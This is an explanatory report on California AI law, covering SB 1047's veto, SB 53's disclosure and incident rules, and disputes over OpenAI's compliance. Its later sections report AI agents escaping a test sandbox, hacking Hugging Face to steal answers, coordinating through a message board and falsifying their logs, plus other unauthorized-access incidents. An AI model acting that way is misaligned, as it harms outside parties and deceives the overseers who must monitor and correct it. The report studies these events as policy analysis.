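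Those requirements will apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a decision about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. A company must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and in many cases let them opt out. It can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. For hiring, it can also refuse them if the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The company must also carry out a risk assessment, which is the closest equivalent to Colorado's impact assessment outside the vetoed bills.

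The word "replaces" is the weak point in the rules. A decision falls outside them if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. That requires more than a glance at a list of scores, but the company makes the initial judgment about whether its reviewers meet the test. New York City's rules leave employers a similar choice.

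Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* notes that California finalized two sets of AI regulations in 2025. One set, from the Civil Rights Council, applies existing discrimination law to employers' software. It makes the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of an employer's bias testing relevant when a worker brings a claim. Connecticut's SB 5 uses the same four terms in the same order, so at least one part of California's approach spread to another state.

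### The No Robo Bosses Act

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill in 2025, SB 7, on how employers use software to manage workers. It would have required employers to give notice before and after using an automated system, list all such systems in the workplace, and give workers access to the data behind a firing or disciplinary decision. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone for those decisions or using it to infer a worker's protected traits (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

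Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that its notices would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and that the bill might take away a useful way of rewarding good workers. He also told lawmakers to see how the privacy agency's rules worked before legislating, though the rules on automated decisions would not take effect for another 14 months.

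Senator Jerry McNerney's 2026 bill, SB 947, dropped the notice before use, the list of systems and the coverage of hiring. The version that the Senate approved in May would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict their behavior (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The ban is missing from his office's August summary of the final bill, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The Assembly passed the final bill by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10.

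Newsom signed it on September 30, his last day to act on bills. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. The same day, he signed SB 951, which requires employers to say in layoff notices when AI has replaced the jobs. Connecticut's similar rule began the next day.

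SB 947 cannot take effect before January 2027. It forbids employers to fire or discipline anyone based on software alone. If an employer relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, and the employer must tell the worker that it used the software.

Software might flag a warehouse worker for dismissal because of a low productivity score. Under the privacy rules, the warehouse does not have to notify her if a qualified manager reviews the score and her record and is free to reject the recommendation. Under SB 947, a manager who relies mainly on the score must find other evidence to support it, such as shift records or a supervisor's account. That search might show that the scanner had been broken for a week. SB 947 therefore protects her in a case the privacy rules might not cover, but only once she has the job and only when the employer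 wants to punish or dismiss her.

She could not sue under SB 947 if the manager skipped that step. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor would have to bring the case.

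## Why was California's first frontier AI bill vetoed?

In the summer of 2024, while senators were narrowing Bauer-Kahan's bill to employment, the California Assembly was considering SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced in February. The bill would have required companies that build the most powerful AI models to take precautions against disasters such as a biological attack. It did not regulate hiring or lending software. Both chambers passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

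### What the bill required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) that reached Newsom covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that no such model was yet known to exist.

A separate rule applied to companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on extra data. Such a company would have taken on all of a developer's duties if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a covered model for legal research would have had none of those duties.

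The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing, with little human supervision, what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

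Under the bill, a developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training run, the model and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer decided most of the details, but it had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets or public safety.

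Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, the bill required an independent auditor to check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

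The bill would have barred companies from punishing employees and contractors who reported a violation to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. It would also have protected those who reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, but seek the largest fines only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines would have been limited to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the limits would have been $15 million and $45 million.

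### The August amendments

Those limits on fines were new. The Senate had passed a tougher version in May, and on July 23 Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state tells companies how to prevent catastrophes and fines them for falling short before any harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product.

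Anthropic wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans and punish them only for having no plan, lying about it or creating an imminent danger. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist had used the model.

On August 15 the committee approved the bill with many of these changes. The table compares the earlier text with the final one. The last column relies on Anthropic's letter and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin wrote the overview for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill.

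| Subject | Before the amendments | As passed | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division to receive companies' filings, issue guidance and oversee auditors | No division; an existing agency updates the thresholds and writes guidance and audit rules, with a nine-member board approving them | Anthropic, and others worried about bureaucracy |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent such a risk | Anthropic objected to the old standard |
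| Fines | Available without any harm | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Compliance filings | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal penalty | Anthropic |
| Safety protocol | Filed with the division | Published with redactions; full copy to the attorney general on request | Anthropic |
| Testing | Specific tests described before training | Tests recorded before release | Anthropic |
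| Fine-tuned models | Covered at 3 × 10^25 operations | Must also cost more than $10 million | Anthropic; Calvin presents it as protection for open-source developers |
| Pricing | Uniform public prices for models and computing power | Dropped | Startups and larger companies, including Anthropic |

The new standard of care matters most when something unexpected goes wrong. Suppose a developer tests its model against every known way of getting help with a bioweapon, and a user then finds a new one. Under the old wording, the state could have argued that the tests had failed to provide the promised assurance. Under the final text, a court would ask whether the developer had been as careful as a reasonable company, considering the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers.

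Under the amended bill, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to write a safety protocol if it had none, but could not seek a fine until there was harm or an imminent threat. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Legislators restricted court orders less than Anthropic had requested but fines more, since its proposal would have let the state enforce the duty to have a protocol and to be honest about it.

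Legislators also refused several of Anthropic's requests. They kept the requirement that cloud providers check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. They also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted extended to 15 days, and the catch-all category of critical harm. The version the Assembly privacy committee considered in June would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before a release, starting in 2028. The final text required yearly audits starting in 2026, but a company could release its model whatever the auditor recommended.

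Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments were "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought Wiener had appeased a couple of leading companies and done little for universities and open-source developers.

### Votes, supporters and opponents

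Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The Senate passed the early version 32 to 1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, though the Senate's 30 would have been enough in that chamber.

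The bill's best-known academic supporters were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a license to train or release a model. Large developers had already promised many of the same measures, but the professors did not trust voluntary promises from companies with so much money at stake. They thought catastrophic risks might emerge within years. Elon Musk also backed the bill (Ghaffary 2024), two years before his company xAI sued over Colorado's act.

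After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its strongest argument for the bill was that several companies had published safety policies, but no law stopped them from misleading the public about whether they followed them. It still worried that auditors would have to judge vague terms such as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could seek court orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Anthropic endorsed California's next frontier bill, SB 53, with fewer reservations, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

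OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them (OpenAI, 2024). It also argued that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's efforts, but it saw a role for states in narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Anthropic agreed that federal regulation might be better in theory, but correctly doubted that Congress would act in time.

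Eight Democrats from California's delegation in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and San Francisco's mayor also opposed it. In a longer letter to the Assembly speaker after the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the whistleblower protections and the new duty to publish safety protocols. But they argued that the tests and standards the bill depended on barely existed, and that controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons would work better. Such controls might help against a biological attack but would do nothing about cyberattacks. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator. Anthropic's success in getting the bill amended in August gives that worry some support.

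Meta, Google, the Mozilla open-source group and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also criticized the bill. Meta's main concern was open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. In an August 7 letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren predicted that developers would stop publishing such models if the law held them responsible for how others used them, and that small companies building on free models would then suffer. Lofgren also objected to a requirement for "kill switches".

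The objection to kill switches was mistaken, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The Assembly's privacy committee had already explained in June that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The worry about liability was more serious, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a developer's protocol had to address the risks of later modifications. The bill was meant to discourage developers from publishing a model that would help someone kill thousands of people once its safeguards were removed. But a cautious developer who could not predict every modification might also hold back a harmless model.

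The August amendments reduced that risk for the original developer by clarifying that its model must have materially contributed to the harm. They also left an apparent drafting error. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded the cheap modifications people feared most, which shows how hard it was to fit open models into the bill.

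### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the two arguments that opponents had pressed hardest, that there was no real problem to solve and that a state should not regulate national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

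Newsom argued that a model's cost and the amount of computation used to train it are poor guides to how dangerous it is. He said the bill would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous or more so, and would risk holding back innovation that benefits the public.

Supporters could reply that the computing threshold only decided which developers had to test their models for danger. A developer whose model proved harmless could still release it. Without some easy way of sorting models, the state would have to examine all of them, including those of the startups that critics wanted to protect. The bill also required a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027, taking into account how much computing power had gone into models that proved dangerous.

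That answer has a gap, because the agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum. If a laboratory spent $5 million training a biology model that could design a dangerous virus, no update would bring the model under the bill. Also, as prices fell, a training run that cost $110 million one year might cost $60 million a few years later, and a new model of the same size would then be exempt even though it was no safer.

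Newsom's objection to the bill's fixed minimum cost is sound, but it is a reason to widen the bill. The veto left small and large models equally unregulated. He accepted the computing threshold a year later when he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

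This reasoning underlies automated-decision laws such as Colorado's, where the harm comes from how the deployer uses the software. It is a poor fit for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A person could use a general-purpose chatbot to plan a chemical attack at home, which no regulator would label a high-risk setting. Only the developer can test for that danger before release.

Newsom also overstated the burden on ordinary uses. The duties fell on the company that trained a covered model, not on a restaurant chain that used it to answer customers' questions or a startup that adapted it for legal research. His objection is stronger for a very large model with a narrow purpose, such as weather forecasting. Its developer would have had to write a protocol and pay for audits although nobody could plausibly misuse the model, but the expense would have been small next to a training budget of over $100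 million.

Newsom also wrote that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security about the technology. This argument depends partly on his first, since people would be misled only if the danger came from smaller models.

The bill could also have misled people about the large models. Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, and the auditor would have checked whether the company had met its legal duties, not whether the model was safe. Someone who heard that the state required audits might have assumed otherwise. But companies were already making safety promises that nobody outside could check, and those could also give false comfort. The bill would at least have let an auditor and the attorney general see the full documents. Newsom offered no evidence about how the public would react, and the same argument could be made against almost any safety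 law that does not cover everything.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how quickly AI's abilities were growing and where they were heading. He wrote that California's rules had to rest on evidence and science, and pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and risk studies by his own agencies.

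In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". His reply relies on the experts' credentials and does not supply the analysis Newsom wanted.

Trade groups had asked for examples of past disasters. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. Newsom could not consistently rely on the lack of past disasters, because he had just written that the state must act before a catastrophe. Anthropic also gave him some evidence of a trend, telling him that its work with experts on biological and cyber threats pointed to serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

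Newsom had a stronger case on which precautions work, because the evidence was much thinner. Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", and Anthropic, which ended up favoring the bill, agreed that the science was young. A law that fixed particular tests in 2024 could have locked in bad ones. But the August amendments had largely dealt with this risk by letting developers design their own tests and revise them each year. The bill would also have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to keep detailed test results and report incidents. The objection would have been a good reason to reject the earlier version, but it justified close supervision of the agency's rules more than a veto of the final text.

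Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms could be true if the bill covered the wrong models. But Newsom did not say how the state should choose which models to cover, and a system that assessed every model's actual risk would have covered far more companies than SB 1047.

### Pressure on the governor

It is unclear what persuaded Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that the veto followed "fierce opposition" from the technology industry, including OpenAI and Meta, and from prominent AI researchers and members of Congress. Before the decision, KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported signs that industry pressure could prevail. Newsom had recently signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia and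 started a trial of AI for tax advice, which, according to the article, raised doubts about his willingness to regulate. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action had sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy industry.

These accounts show that Newsom was under pressure and had reasons to want good relations with AI companies, but not that he would have signed the bill otherwise. Olle also had an obvious interest in that explanation. Newsom's veto message is mixed evidence of the companies' influence. He described AI as "still in its infancy", a phrase the eight House members had used about methods for reducing its risks, and like them he preferred rules against risks that had already been demonstrated. But he dismissed OpenAI's leading argument, that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and never mentioned open models,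 Meta's chief concern. He also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

The timing of Newsom's objections is easier to criticize. He explained them after the legislature's session ended on August 31, when nobody could amend SB 1047. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed. Newsom's office does not usually comment on pending bills, but if it had done so in August, legislators could have let the agency cover cheaper models that proved dangerous, which would have answered Newsom's best argument.

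## What did California pass instead, and is it working?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that drew on their advice. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report certain serious incidents to the state. Critics have used the law to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own promises, but the state does not appear to have fined anyone, and the reporting rule did not cover the incident that most alarmed legislators.

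### The working group's advice

The leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models were Fei-Fei Li of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their March 2025 draft asked legislators to require risk disclosure from companies, set up independent evaluation of models, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The final version followed in June.

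The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should let them choose their own precautions but make them disclose enough for others to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report by 13 writers including Cuéllar, describes the problem this approach is meant to solve. A state that regulates too early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 covers.

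Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he rewrote it around the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). That version would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, protected contractors who reported dangers, and let the attorney general change the definition of covered developers.

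Legislators removed all four provisions in amendments on August 29 and September 5. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the changes. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025) that they came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but his staff would not say who had asked for which edit. Legislators also made the bill stricter late in the process by lowering the number of deaths that defined a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50, after Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from.

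The Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. The law requires a large developer to explain its approach to using outside evaluators but lets the developer decide how much to use them. Descriptions of SB 53 that mention mandatory audits are based on an earlier draft.

Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection became law in a reduced form, but independent evaluation did not become law. Most of what legislators removed came from the "verify" half of the group's advice.

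### What the law requires

SB 53 has two tiers. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. San Francisco Public Press counted five covered companies when the law was signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

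Developers in the lower tier have to publish only basic facts when they release a model, such as its languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. They must also report incidents and must not punish safety staff who speak up. Because the tiers depend on revenue, a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold little could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's without publishing any assessment of its dangers. SB 1047 used training cost rather than revenue, so it would have covered that startup in full.

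A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law does not set any particular standard for these disclosures.

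Once a company publishes its framework, however, it has to comply with it. That makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises a particular test breaks the law by skipping it, and would face much less legal risk if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report summarizes the risk assessments done under the developer's framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. The developer can include this information in the model's system card, the technical document that companies already publish with most major releases. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why, but it must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives officials no specific right to read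 the redacted parts, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full safety protocol.

As in Connecticut's law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the model must contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

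- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

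The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The July draft had also covered thefts that created only a safety risk. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said this mattered because a thief with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Under the final text, a developer that discovers such a theft does not have to report it until somebody gets hurt, when a warning is much less useful.

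Large developers must also send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The working group had warned that a capable model might deceive its developer before anyone outside the company had access to it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing it. California's general labor code still protects an engineer on another team who reports a violation of the law, but neither statute clearly protects one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally,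 with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and depend on its severity.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with SB 53 as he signed it.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
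| Updating the definition | A state agency changes the number of operations | The Department of Technology advises, and the legislature decides |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Before training | Safety protocol and protection against theft | No separate duties |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and all copies it controls | None |
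| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent; only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; no harm needed |

SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold despite Newsom's criticism of it, and drops the fixed minimum cost. It still does not cover the small, specialized models he said he was worried about. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it may propose measures based on what a model can do, which SB 1047's agency could not have done.

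SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that misleads the public or ignores its framework even if nobody has been harmed. But its fines are much smaller: for a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, while under SB 1047 it would have been $15 million.

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it leaves out Anthropic's proposal that a company share liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe.

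### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute under the law began five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

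In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

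OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it clarified the wording in the safety report for the model in question instead of amending the framework beforehand. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading the public, but the duty to comply with the framework is separate. A court would have to decide whether an unclear rule should count against the company that wrote it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no outcome appears to be public.

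In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific regulatory obligations. Under it, the company assigns each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

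OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations.

This allegation is harder to answer than the one in February. If OpenAI assessed the models as its new framework describes, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not assess them that way, it failed to follow the framework. The Preparedness evaluations could arguably stand in for some of the missing tiers, but according to the Midas Project they do not assess loss of control at all. That omission is serious because a model evading its developer's control is one of the three routes to catastrophe named in the law.

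The case also shows how limited SB 53 is. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described it as a requirement to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Without the law, though, the missing tiers would have been a broken promise rather than a possible legal violation.

### The hack that did not count

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test. They used a software flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs.

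At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the definition supports him, because the hack injured nobody and no one has suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The rule on deception is less clear. The falsified logs look like an attempt to get around monitoring. The exception for tests applies only if the test was designed to provoke that behavior, and this one measured hacking skill. It is still unclear whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably have concluded that it did, since hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

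Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right that the bill would have required the attack to be reported, because it defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. An auditor would have checked whether OpenAI was following its safety protocol, and might or might not have noticed the flaw in the test environment.

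The lack of mandatory audits did affect what the public learned afterward. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, were able to investigate because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

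OpenAI had another containment failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company said in November that it had responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Neither OpenAI nor the state appears to have said whether the company reported the incident under SB 53. On the reading Snow gave in August, it may not have had to. The public can't find out through a records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the act.

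Officials have responded mostly by other means. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In an August 4 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Those states cannot enforce SB 53.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

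In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had declined to support until Newsom signed it. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not a model that escaped its test environment and did nothing to anyone else, or the theft of a model from its developer.

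The legislative session was almost over by then, so Newsom acted by executive order in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about independent AI auditors and appointed four outside experts to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws.

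The state published its first recommended updates on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident.
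- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations would restore the audits and shutdown rule that were in the vetoed SB 1047 but not in SB 53, and in places they go further than SB 1047. The state, rather than the developer, would set the safety standards and could decide when to shut a model down. The baseline standards would also apply to every AI developer, including companies whose products pose no risk of catastrophe.

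The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He will need support from the legislature, which removed audits from SB 53 in 2025.

### What the January reports can reveal

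SB 53's own reviews begin on January 1, 2027. By then, the Department of Technology must give its first advice on the law's definitions, separately from the November recommendations, and a plan is due for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research that the law proposed. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports.

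Until those reports appear, nobody outside the state government and the companies can know how many incidents developers have reported, or whether any safety employee has come forward. Even then, the figures will be anonymous and combined, so they will not show which company had a problem. They will also leave out incidents that a developer decided it did not have to report. A first count of zero could mean either that developers had a safe year or that they had agreed with Snow that escapes like OpenAI's do not count.

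## How did New York and Illinois change California's law?

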